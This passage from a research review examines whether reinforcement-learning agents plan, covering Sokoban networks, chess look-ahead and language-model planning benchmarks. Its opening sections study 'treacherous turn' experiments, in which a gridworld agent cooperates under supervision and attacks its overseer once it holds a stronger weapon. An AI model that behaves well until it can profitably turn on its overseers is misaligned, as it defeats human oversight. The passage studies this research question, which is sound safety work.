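With the ordinary bow, Link fails once on average before he kills the shopkeeper, so he receives about 10 in penalties to reach a heart worth 1. He avoids this penalty with the bow of light. Anyone who knows these rules can work out that Link should deliver crystals until he has the bow of light.

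Trazzi's agent had no model of the rules and used tabular Q-learning, like the simple learner in the two-room example. After 2,000 episodes, it delivered crystals for the first 100 steps and then killed the shopkeeper every time.

A critic replied in the comments that this was not a real treacherous turn, because the agent had learned to misbehave over many trials. In a real one, the critic wrote, the agent understands its environment well enough to "predict the payoff of misbehaving before taking any overt actions". Trazzi agreed. He had already said in the post that his agent did not model the supervisor or conceal its intentions. It had learned two behaviours and switched between them depending on which bow it could see it had.

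Trazzi added that an agent could make the critic's prediction only if it already knew what overseers tend to punish. An agent that hadn't learned this from experience would need another source, such as books, Wikipedia articles or watching others, and he had no way to build that.

Another commenter asked why Trazzi didn't give a planner the rules of the game, so that it would turn on the shopkeeper in its first episode. Someone replied that this would work, but that an agent able to generalise to unknown dynamics might be more interesting and convincing. Like AlphaZero, a planner given the rules could use them to predict the payoff.

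Trazzi's agent practised in the game itself, so it learned about the shopkeeper by actually shooting him and receiving the penalties. One defender of the demonstration suggested thinking of the first 1,999 episodes as happening in Link's mind and only the last as real, but that would instead be a fair description of Dreamer, which practises in a model it has learned.

### The replication at Johns Hopkins

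Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that Trazzi's agent had learned even less than the critic supposed. It had memorised one exact sequence of actions, which earned a high reward because the map always started out the same. When the researchers moved Link's starting position, the agent failed completely.

The researchers, at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, then tried to get the same behaviour from a deep agent. They placed Link, the crystal, the hole and the heart at random, so that no single sequence of actions would work. They also changed the rewards so that once Link had the bow of light, killing the shopkeeper always earned more reward than delivering crystals. A near-perfect scripted agent earned about 43 points per episode when it had the bow throughout and 18 when it never had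 it.

The deep agent learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used model-free algorithm. It had trouble learning even to deliver crystals. Once it could, it stopped exploring and kept delivering them after it received the bow of light, so it never found the plan that earned more than twice as much reward. The researchers produced the switch to that plan only by training it directly, either by rewarding nothing else while Link had the bow or by having a network copy the scripted agent.

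This null result shows that a standard deep agent can miss a much better plan when it already has one that works. The result is weak evidence that such agents can't predict payoffs, because this agent probably lacked the necessary facts. To work out that killing the shopkeeper has a high payoff, it would have to know that the bow of light always kills and that the machine is safe to use once he is dead. An agent that only delivers crystals learns neither fact. A better test would train the agent on each fact in a separate setting and then record its first choice when both apply.

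A success would also have been hard to interpret, because PPO would have found the plan by trying it, which was the critic's complaint about the original agent. The failure may also be specific to this small gridworld. Ashcraft and colleagues suggest that the penalty at every step may have outweighed other rewards, and that the important events may have been too rare to learn from. They think other environments or training methods might still produce a true treacherous turn.

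### Learning across many tasks

Discussing his gridworld, Trazzi suggested that an agent that faced many different supervisors might learn a general rule about waiting until it is stronger, though he knew of no algorithm that would generalise in this way. *Meta-reinforcement learning* is a similar approach, used with much simpler tasks, in which an agent is trained on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one of the same kind quickly.

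*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments with a recurrent network, which has a memory. At each step, the network received the current observation, its last action and the reward for that action. A model-free algorithm adjusted the network's weights over thousands of episodes, each with a slightly different task. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new tasks. From then on, the network could store what it learned only in its memory, and it could learn by a different method from the algorithm that had trained it.

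One of their tests was a version of the *two-step task*, which neuroscientists use to tell planning from habit. In terms of doors and rooms, it works like this. The left door leads to a red room three times out of four and to a blue room otherwise. The right door has the opposite odds. In each episode, one room pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.1, and the agent has ten trials in which to find the better room and profit from it. If the red room is better, the doors have these payoffs:

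left = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

right = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

Trials with an unusual outcome show how an agent learns. Suppose the right door usually leads to the blue room, but the agent takes the left door, arrives there anyway and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner raises its rating of the left door because it took that door before the reward. A planner raises its estimate of the blue room, so it switches to the right door. The table shows what each tends to do on the next trial.

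| Last trial | Simple model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual room, reward | Same door | Same door |
| Usual room, no reward | Other door | Other door |
| Unusual room, reward | Same door | Other door |
| Unusual room, no reward | Other door | Same door |

The network behaved like the planner, although a model-free algorithm had trained it. When the researchers withheld reward information from the network, its performance fell to chance. According to *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Neuroscience* (2023), Wang and colleagues argued in 2018 that the brain's prefrontal cortex resembles such a system, and their model explained the two-step result, among other findings.

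### Habits that look like plans

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that an agent can produce a planner's pattern of choices without planning. In simulations of the original two-step task, a planner got a reward on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) also found that planning brings no advantage in that task. Researchers who want planning to give an advantage therefore tend to use simpler versions with a clearer difference between good and bad choices. In the simpler version that Akam and colleagues studied, the planner got a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

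Such changes can make the usual analysis misleading. In the simpler version, even the basic model-free learner showed some of the planner's pattern. When an agent takes the better door, it usually arrives in the better room and gets a reward. But the agent mostly takes that door when it already strongly prefers it, so it would probably have repeated the choice whatever happened on that trial. Correcting the analysis for this tendency to repeat good choices removes the effect.

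Two other strategies pass the corrected analysis. In the first, the agent uses the last trial as a cue and learns by trial and error what to do after each combination of room and result, such as going left after a reward in the red room. It needs only four such habits and never represents where the doors lead. In the second, the agent keeps a running estimate of which room is better and has two habits, going left when red is better and right when blue is better. Both strategies earned more than the usual model-free ones, so training would favour them.

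The network trained by Wang and colleagues could easily have learned either strategy, because the doors had the same odds in every episode. A habit such as "after a reward in the red room, go left" was always correct, and the network had many chances to practise it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their result has other interpretations and cite this objection. If the doors had swapped their odds at random between episodes, such a habit would have failed about half the time, and the network would have had to learn where each door led.

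*What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) supports an interpretation close to the running estimate. In its experiments, the agents' memory behaved like a *belief state*, a summary of what an agent's experience so far implies about its current task. The paper suggests that this helps explain the model-based behaviour that Wang and colleagues observed. Such an agent can sensibly change its preference after a single result, but it may simply have learned a response to each belief.

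Akam and colleagues note that researchers have traditionally treated reward revaluation as the gold-standard test. The usual version is harder to pass by habit because the animal has had no practice with the changed reward. A meta-learning agent that met thousands of changed rewards in training would have had such practice, and could learn to pass this test by habit too.

### Choosing an image that has never paid

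Another experiment by Wang and colleagues is closer to predicting the payoff of something untried. In each episode, the network saw the same two images ten times, in random positions. Looking at one earned a reward of 1, and looking at the other earned a reward of −1. The test images had never appeared in training. The first choice in an episode could only be a guess, but from the second trial onwards, the best networks always chose the rewarded image.

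When the first guess was wrong, these networks switched to an image that had never earned them anything, because a rule they had learned from other images implied that it must be the good one. Trazzi said his agent would need knowledge from elsewhere, and this rule is a simple example. The inference is very short, though, and the networks had been trained on a great many pairs that required it. Training was also unreliable, and only 43% of runs reached this level, even with the best settings.

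Wang and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment in which a similar network had to find a goal in a maze. The maze stayed the same, but the goal moved between episodes. The network needed about 100 steps to first find the goal in an episode and about 30 to return to it afterwards. A network without memory showed no such improvement. The goal was always in one of four alcoves, so the network could have learned a route to each alcove in training and then remembered only which one to use. The faster return therefore doesn't show that the network planned a route to a new goal.

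### Sokoban without a model

An agent has less room to rely on practised routes in a puzzle that is different every time, such as Sokoban, where it pushes boxes onto targets. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on this game. Its memory forms a grid that matches the layout of the level, and each part of the grid updates mainly from its neighbours. The standard version has three layers of memory and runs through all of them three times before every move. The network learns from rewards by a model-free algorithm, and no part of it is designed to simulate moves or compare plans.

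The researchers defined planning by its effects. They considered a network that has learned to imitate a planning algorithm almost perfectly. If such a network counts as planning, the definition can't depend on finding an explicit search inside it. They therefore looked for three signs of planning: that the agent copes with new situations, learns from little data and does better when it has more time to think.

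The table shows how many new levels each network solved early in training and at the end. I2A is the imagination-augmented agent of Weber and colleagues, which uses a learned model. ATreeC and VIN are structured like a planning algorithm, while the other networks are general-purpose.

| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep network without memory) | 14% | 96% |
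| Convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM (memory without a grid) | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | 12% | 56% |

Solving a new level takes a new sequence of familiar steps, one the network was never rewarded for, so DRC can't have succeeded by repeating stored solutions. It could still have succeeded through good general habits, such as never pushing a box into a corner. The ResNet solved 96% of the levels with no memory of its earlier computation, so a network can score highly without developing a plan over several moves. A deep network might look ahead to some extent within a single pass, but the scores can't show whether it does.

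Harder levels give better evidence. The "medium" set consists of levels that a small DRC network, with its memory erased before every move, had failed to solve in ten attempts. The standard DRC network, trained on such levels, solved 91.5% of them. In another test, networks trained on levels with four boxes had to solve levels with seven. The standard DRC network's success rate fell by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for the smallest version of DRC and 34 for I2A.

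DRC also needed relatively few levels to learn from. After training on 10,000 levels, it did only 6.5 points worse on new levels than on those it had practised. The smallest version did 33.5 points worse.

### More time before the first move

The most direct behavioural evidence comes from an experiment in which Guez and colleagues forced a trained DRC network to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each medium level. The level didn't change during those steps, so the network could only continue to process what it had already seen. Its success rate rose by about 5%. The LSTM, whose memory has no grid, didn't improve.

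An agent with a fixed response to each screen would gain nothing from waiting, so DRC must have computed something during those steps that improved its later moves. The improvement is modest and doesn't show what the network computed. It might have compared the results of several plans or traced which squares a box can reach.

*Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* (2024) tracked the effect while training a new copy of the network. The benefit of eight extra steps appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, then grew for hard levels but shrank for medium ones, perhaps because the network learned to solve those without waiting. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that DRC outperforms MuZero in Sokoban, and uses probes to investigate whether DRC's behaviour is planning or only a set of complicated heuristics.

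Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A large DRC network solved 80% of them in less than 48 minutes. A tree search guided by the smallest DRC network solved 94%, but took ten hours.

DRC has the same weakness as the agent that kept delivering crystals. When Guez and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 levels, it solved a smaller share of its training levels than networks with more varied training did. A large set contains easy levels that prepare the network for harder ones. With a small set, the network may never solve some levels even once, so it has no success on them to learn from. An agent that is good at working out new solutions to familiar kinds of problem may therefore still need luck or a suitable sequence of training problems to acquire that skill.

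All of these tests also kept the rules and goal of Sokoban the same. They are evidence that DRC can handle new action sequences in new layouts, but they don't show what it would do if, for example, players could pull boxes or had to keep them off the targets.

### Foraging in unfamiliar arenas

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, an environment for studying agents as biologists study animals. Unlike a Sokoban player, who sees the whole board, the agent sees only a window of 9 by 11 squares in an arena of 96 by 96. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food occurs in scattered patches that run out and slowly recover. Every episode takes place in a new arena, so the agent can't learn a map in advance. It earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half of their maximum.

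The agent was a recurrent network trained with PPO, the algorithm that had failed in the shopkeeper gridworld. It stayed near its starting point early in training, then rather suddenly began to travel much further after about 20,000 rounds of updates. An agent trained with PPO can therefore replace its first routine with a better one, at least in an environment where staying put works badly enough. This is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the earlier failure.

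With its weights frozen, the trained network first explored new arenas in loops that started and ended near its starting point, each covering a new direction. Later it mostly travelled directly between patches it had already found. A version without memory did much worse.

To find out how the agent chose its next patch, the researchers compared each patch it went to with the others it knew. It tended to prefer patches it had visited recently, where it had seen many cows but eaten few. It avoided patches where it had met more predators. These preferences make sense if the agent estimates what each visit will bring, but they would also follow from a simple habit of returning to places with many cows and few predators, which training in thousands of arenas could reinforce.

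The researchers therefore also trained a simple decoder to predict the agent's future position from the 512 numbers in the network's memory. It did better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps ahead. In a later post with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call this a strong indicator of planning. They acknowledge that behaviour alone can hardly show whether an agent plans, since an agent that walks towards food may be planning its route, deciding from moment to moment or following a simple rule.

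The decoding result depends on an extra training task. Besides learning from rewards, the network learned to output its current position relative to where it started. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this task, the decoder did no better than chance and the agent did worse in large arenas, so rewards alone did not give the network a usable representation of its position. The network trained with the task was still model-free in the sense that it never learned to predict the next state.

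The decoder's success may also have a simpler explanation than planning. An agent walking steadily east will probably be further east in 50 steps, so a decoder that can read its position and direction can often predict where it will be. Even a decoder that read a real plan would reveal only the route the agent went on to take. An agent that chooses a route for its payoff must also estimate the payoffs of the alternatives, and the decoder experiments did not test for such estimates.

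## Planning found inside model-free networks

DRC's behaviour in Sokoban suggests that it plans, but good enough habits could produce the same moves. If DRC plans, its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing the board, should contain future moves before the agent makes them. These planned moves should change when they lead nowhere, and altering them in the activations should change what the agent does.

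Internal evidence can also show whether an agent uses its model of the world, which the theorem by Richens and colleagues leaves open.

### Probes and interventions

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations after the network has finished learning. Suppose a network represents one square of the board by a list of numbers g, and researchers want to know whether g contains the direction in which the agent will push a box off that square. They run the agent through many levels, record g for every square and note what later happened there. The probe learns a list of weights w for each possible answer, calculates a score for each and picks the highest:

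score for an answer = w · g

A probe this simple can't solve a Sokoban level by itself, so if it predicts well, the network has probably already computed most of what the probe predicts. To check this, researchers train a similar probe on the raw board or on the activations of an untrained network.

Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information it detects, which may be a by-product with no effect on the agent's moves. Researchers therefore also change the activations so that the probe gives a different output, then watch what the agent does.

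For example, suppose g is (0.5, 2), the weights for "up" are (1, 0) and the weights for "right" are (0, 1). The scores are 0.5 and 2, so the probe predicts a push to the right. Adding the weights for "up" twice changes g to (2.5, 2), and the probe now predicts a push upwards. If the agent then pushes the box up, these numbers help to determine its moves. If it still pushes right, the probe may have found only a by-product. A small change may have no effect, and a large one can disrupt the whole network.

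### Arrows on the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues applied both methods to a DRC agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers trained probes to read two things from them:

- whether the agent will step onto the square later in the episode and, if so, from which direction it will next do so
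- whether the agent will push a box off the square later and, if so, in which direction the next box will go

Each probe outputs up, down, left, right or never. The correct label depends on what the agent does later, so it isn't visible on the board.

The agent never uses most squares, so a probe could be right most of the time by always answering "never". Bush and colleagues therefore measured F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. A probe scores high on an answer only if it finds most of the squares where that answer is correct and rarely gives it elsewhere. For box pushes, a probe that read a single square of the middle layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on each of the four directions. A probe that read the same square of the raw board scored 0 on three directions and 0.31 on the other. The raw-board probe still scored only about 0.4 when it also read the eight neighbouring squares. Probes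 for the agent's own steps scored somewhat lower than those for box pushes, at 0.82 to 0.83 for a single square of the middle layer.

The researchers also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up. In predicting the agent's action up to ten steps ahead, probes that read a whole layer did only slightly better than probes that read the raw board. The network's plan is therefore more like a set of arrows drawn on the board than a list of moves.

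### How the arrows form

The probes can decode the plan after each of the three passes DRC makes before a move. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 passes, the decoded plan became steadily better at predicting the agent's later actions.

The arrows grow in chains, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the chains meet. This resembles *bidirectional search*, although nobody designed DRC to search. MuZero's tree search only works forwards. Searching from both ends can save a lot of work. With three options at every step, a ten-step forward search has to consider 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, while two five-step searches that meet in the middle consider 2 × 3⁵ = 486. DRC can also extend several chains in a single pass, because it updates every square at once.

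The network also drops routes that can't work. In one hand-made level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent couldn't have got behind it to push it on to the target. Over the next few passes, these arrows disappeared and a longer route formed. In other levels, the arrows led two boxes to the same target, and the arrows for one box then switched to a free target.

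When the researchers blocked a planned route with a new wall during an episode, the network formed another route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in three of the five levels they show. The network may therefore be better at abandoning a blocked route than at finding a new shortcut, though a few chosen examples can't establish this.

A larger test used levels with one box and target at the entrance to a corridor and another box and target at the far end. The tempting move, pushing the nearer box straight onto its target, blocks the corridor and makes the level impossible to solve. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one at 6 squares, two at 10 and three at 14. With too few waiting steps, it made the tempting move.

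A search backwards from the end of the corridor would produce this result. It shows that the agent's first move depends on a computation about a distant part of the level, but not that the network compares complete plans, because any signal that spreads from square to square takes longer to travel down a long corridor.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the arrows affect the agent's behavior, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Each set had 25 designs in eight orientations. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route and its weights for an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they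 made changes of similar size with the weights of untrained probes. The table shows the percentage of successes.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Results varied widely among the untrained probes, so merely disturbing the network sometimes sent the agent the long way. The trained probes were much more reliable. In the examples shown, the remaining arrows also shifted to follow the long route, which suggests that the network had formed a new plan around the change.

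The interventions could also improve the agent's play. The agent solved none of 200 levels like those with the corridor when it had no time to wait. Bush and colleagues added an arrow showing the agent stepping into the corridor entrance, which the network would normally have produced only after more passes. The agent then solved levels it would otherwise have failed.

### Plans on harder levels

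*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports similar experiments on another DRC network, using standard levels that a greedy player can't solve. Its probe for box pushes had an F1 score of 0.86 and predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. Changing a single arrow changed the box's direction as intended in 49% of cases. Some of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box, which the agent did not make. The rate rose to 82.5% when any of the three other directions counted as a success.

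The probe for the agent's own steps had an F1 score of 0.72, but changing its arrows had the intended effect in only 7% of cases, or 21% when any other direction counted as a success. Researchers need interventions because the probe alone would have led them to greatly overestimate how much this information affects the agent's moves.

Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. These circles tend to start when the plan is still poor, and the plan improves faster during them than at other times. Forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The agent seems to have learned to accept slightly less reward in exchange for time to finish its plan.

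### The machinery behind the arrows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the same network further in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that they could read its plan without probes. The network has 96 *channels*, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. They inspected all of them and found that 59 store planned movements. For example, a high number in one of these channels may mean that a box on that square will go right.

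To test their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what chosen channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing this information from the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing it from the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. Changing the channels directly redirected the agent's own steps in 53% of cases, compared with 21% when using the probe. The researchers attribute this difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely varied along with the plan.

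They then examined the weights that build the plan. DRC updates each square with *kernels*, small grids of weights that combine the numbers from neighbouring squares. The plan develops as follows:

1. Some kernels detect boxes, targets and the agent, and place the first arrows beside them.
2. Others extend each chain by a square at a time. An arrow pointing right on one square raises the number for "right" on the next square to the right, or on the previous one if the chain is growing backwards from a target.
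3. If a chain can't continue straight on, further kernels let it turn.
4. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same kernels carry back along the chain. This erases the last part of the route and lets another route replace it.
5. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. After they multiplied the kernels that extend the chains by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They found the same kinds of kernels in four other DRC networks.

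The kernels contain part of the rules of Sokoban, since they extend a "right" arrow to the right, which is where a push to the right moves a box. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe them as part of a learned model of the dynamics. The network is model-free in design and learned the kernels from rewards, without being trained to predict the next state.

### Look-ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that, like AlphaZero, combines a network with tree search. The paper examines only the network, which picks a move in a single pass. Without search, the network still plays well enough for a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess.

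The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it didn't, since these were the most likely to require look-ahead. In one, White gives up a knight, which makes sense only because White's rook can deliver checkmate after a pawn captures the knight.

A simple probe identified the player's follow-up move, two turns ahead, in 92% of the puzzles, compared with only 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

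To test whether Leela uses this information, the researchers ran it on a puzzle but replaced its activations for one square, in one layer, with those from a slightly altered position. This technique is called *activation patching*. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network, so that the difference was likely to involve look-ahead. Patching the square where the follow-up move lands had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The equivalent drop was only to about 37% for the most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands.

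Leela moves information between squares through components called *attention heads*. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing a single connection, from the follow-up move's landing square to the first move's, had an effect at least as large as lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 18%. Other heads each follow the way one type of piece moves, such as the rook. Preventing these heads from using the square where their piece was going to land made the correct first move much less likely in 60% of the puzzles tested. The network therefore seems to use the consequences of the follow-up move, not just its location.

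Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles in which look-ahead was likely, so their results don't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary positions. The selection also favoured sacrifices in which the opponent captures the piece the player has just moved, and the effects were weaker in other puzzles. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the look-ahead depends heavily on the position. In some cases, the network processes information about the board up to seven moves ahead, and it appears to consider more than one line of play.

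*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and argues that learned preferences can override the network's look-ahead when it chooses a move.

A more serious limitation for this question is that the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied learned by imitation, not by trying moves and receiving rewards. It learned to match the results of an earlier version's tree searches, and those searches used the exact rules of chess. Its input also describes which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move. The experiments show that a network can learn to look ahead within a single pass, but not that an agent without a perfect model would learn to do so from reward alone.

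### The kind of novelty tested

Sokoban and chess are deterministic, and the whole board is visible. Both networks also learned from huge numbers of similar positions. The training set for the DRC network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* contained 900,000 levels, all with the same rules and goal. The tested plans were therefore new sequences of familiar steps, sometimes in unusual layouts.

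The kernels give a reason to doubt that DRC could plan for a new goal. They start chains at the targets because training always rewarded the agent for putting boxes there. If the agent instead lost reward for putting boxes on targets, the network would presumably keep producing the same routes until further training changed its weights, because it has no input that describes the reward.

Changed dynamics should cause the same problem. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a pushed block moved at a right angle to the push. If Sokoban had that rule, DRC's kernels would still extend a "right" arrow to the right. Adding or removing a wall is a much milder change because walls still work as they did in training.

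Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban, and preliminary evidence in a DRC agent that plays Mini Pacman. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Feasible routes and predicted payoffs

A network that discards impossible routes has predicted something about their consequences, but it may not have predicted their payoffs. In Sokoban the two are hard to separate. The agent receives 1 for each box it puts on a target, 10 for completing the level and −0.1 for every step. Ignoring the discount, the payoffs for a level with four boxes are:

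solution in 30 steps = 4 + 10 − 3 = 11

solution in 40 steps = 4 + 10 − 4 = 10

last box trapped, 120 steps used = 3 − 12 = −9

Ten extra steps lower the agent's reward by 1, while trapping a box lowers it by about 20. A network that finds any workable route therefore gets most of the available reward without estimating the payoff of any route.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that DRC's arrows nevertheless resemble estimates of value. Targets strengthen the arrows that lead to them, obstacles weaken the arrows that lead to a dead end, and the strongest arrow wins. But they found that an arrow's strength doesn't reflect the length of the route, even though every step reduces the reward. DRC usually chooses the shorter of two routes because that route's chain of arrows connects first. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer one.

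Other results suggest that the network tracks whether a route is possible more than what it will earn. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports a failed search for a representation of each plan's value, and concludes, with low confidence, that DRC doesn't choose between plans by comparing their predicted values. Bush and colleagues removed the agent from some levels, so that no plan could earn anything, and the network still represented routes from boxes to targets. But these levels are very different from those it was trained on, so this result is weak evidence about how it works in normal play.

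A better test would separate a plan's feasibility from its payoff. Suppose one target gave a reward of 1 and a more distant one gave 20, and the agent had time to reach only one. A network that chose whichever chain of arrows was completed first would favour the nearer target. An agent trained on many such levels might also learn to compare the rewards, but ordinary Sokoban gives agents little incentive to do so.

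DRC does produce one explicit estimate of payoff, which comes from a critic that, like DreamerV3's, is used only in training. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the critic counts the squares with active arrows, so that a longer remaining plan gives a lower estimate. If so, the network predicts the payoff of its current plan but doesn't use that prediction to choose the plan.

Chess separates feasibility from payoff better, because almost any legal line of play is feasible but some are better than others. If blocking information about the consequences of a follow-up move makes Leela less likely to play the first move, the network was probably using those consequences to judge how good the first move was. That is closer to predicting a payoff than anything found in DRC, but Leela learned it from searches that used the exact rules of chess.

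## Language models trained with reinforcement learning

Most of the agents described so far learned what actions do from experience in the world they had to act in, or from recordings of it. A language model starts with much more information, because its first stage of training, called *pretraining*, teaches it to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. That text describes the consequences of many actions the model never took. Trazzi thought an agent would need this kind of outside knowledge to foresee the payoff of misbehaving.

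Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model gets a problem with a checkable result, writes out some reasoning and then gives an answer or an action. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the program scores each attempt against the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

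Suppose two of eight attempts solve a puzzle and get a reward of 1, while six fail and get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful attempts get an advantage of about 1.7 and the failures about −0.6. Training then makes the words in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. The reward depends only on the result, but if describing where each option leads tends to help, the model will learn to do it more. It can then compare plans in words before it acts, without anyone having programmed a search.

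It is hard to establish that a plan is untried, because the training text is so large that a similar plan may appear somewhere in it. Researchers therefore disguise familiar problems or invent new ones.

### Planning from written rules

Many planning tests use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation for describing the objects in a problem and each action's conditions and effects. In Blocksworld, for example, a hand can stack block A on block B only if it is holding A and nothing is on top of B. A program can check every step of a proposed plan against these rules.

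PlanBench, a popular collection of planning problems, has become too easy for the best models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested models on four PlanBench problem sets, including a "mystery" Blocksworld with uninformative names. Without help, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97%, compared with 76.6% for GPT-5-mini and 74.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems than PlanBench. PlanBench's Blocksworld has at most five blocks and needs at most 16 steps, while theirs has up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains and did not let the models use tools. They also made a disguised copy of every problem, replacing all names with random strings. The table shows how many of the 360 problems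 each system solved. The last two rows are conventional planning programs, for which names make no difference.

| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |

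Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 to its training on problems that require reasoning. That is plausible, but the two models probably differ in other ways too.

Random names don't fully prevent recall. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a disguised domain from its structure, for instance identifying a grid with pushable boxes as Sokoban. It did this consistently in four domains and never in the other four. Recognition doesn't seem to have helped much, though, because the model solved seven fewer problems in each group of four when the domains were disguised.

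Weaker models plan worse when familiar names are replaced. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced the names in Blocksworld without changing the rules or the best plans. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model always attempted a plan, but it proposed more actions that were malformed or broke the rules. Familiar words may help it recall plans, or they may only help it keep track of where everything is.

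Long plans are difficult because a single invalid step ruins them. If errors were independent, a model that got 99% of steps right would produce a valid 200-step plan only 13% of the time. To succeed half the time, it would need to get about 99.7% right. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) reports that in tests, Claude Sonnet 3.5's plans averaged about 17 actions, of which 11 were executable, while a conventional planner's plans averaged 40. Corrêa and colleagues report several valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one from GPT-5 with 1,729. These are only the successes, so they don't show how quickly the success rate falls as plans get longer.

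In all of these tests, the prompt contains the rules. The models are therefore closer to AlphaZero than to MuZero, except that they have to apply the rules themselves and can get a step wrong. The results show that they can work out new sequences from a description of the dynamics, without trying them first. The planners in an earlier section that faced changed controls couldn't read a description and needed hundreds of episodes to learn the new rules.

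The tests still didn't require the models to plan with actions that had unexpected effects, because renaming an action doesn't change what it does. A harder test would keep Sokoban's familiar words but state that a pushed box moves sideways. A model that relied on recall would then plan as usual and fail. The tests also count any valid plan as a success, even a wasteful one, so, as with the Sokoban network DRC, a model can succeed without comparing the payoffs of several routes.

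### A coherent model or a set of shortcuts

When the prompt doesn't contain the rules, a language model has to rely on what it learned about the world in training. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict sequences also learns a coherent model of what produces them. Earlier work by Vafa and others (2024) studied behaviour on a single task, whereas the 2025 test measures how a network generalises when it has to learn a new task from very little data.

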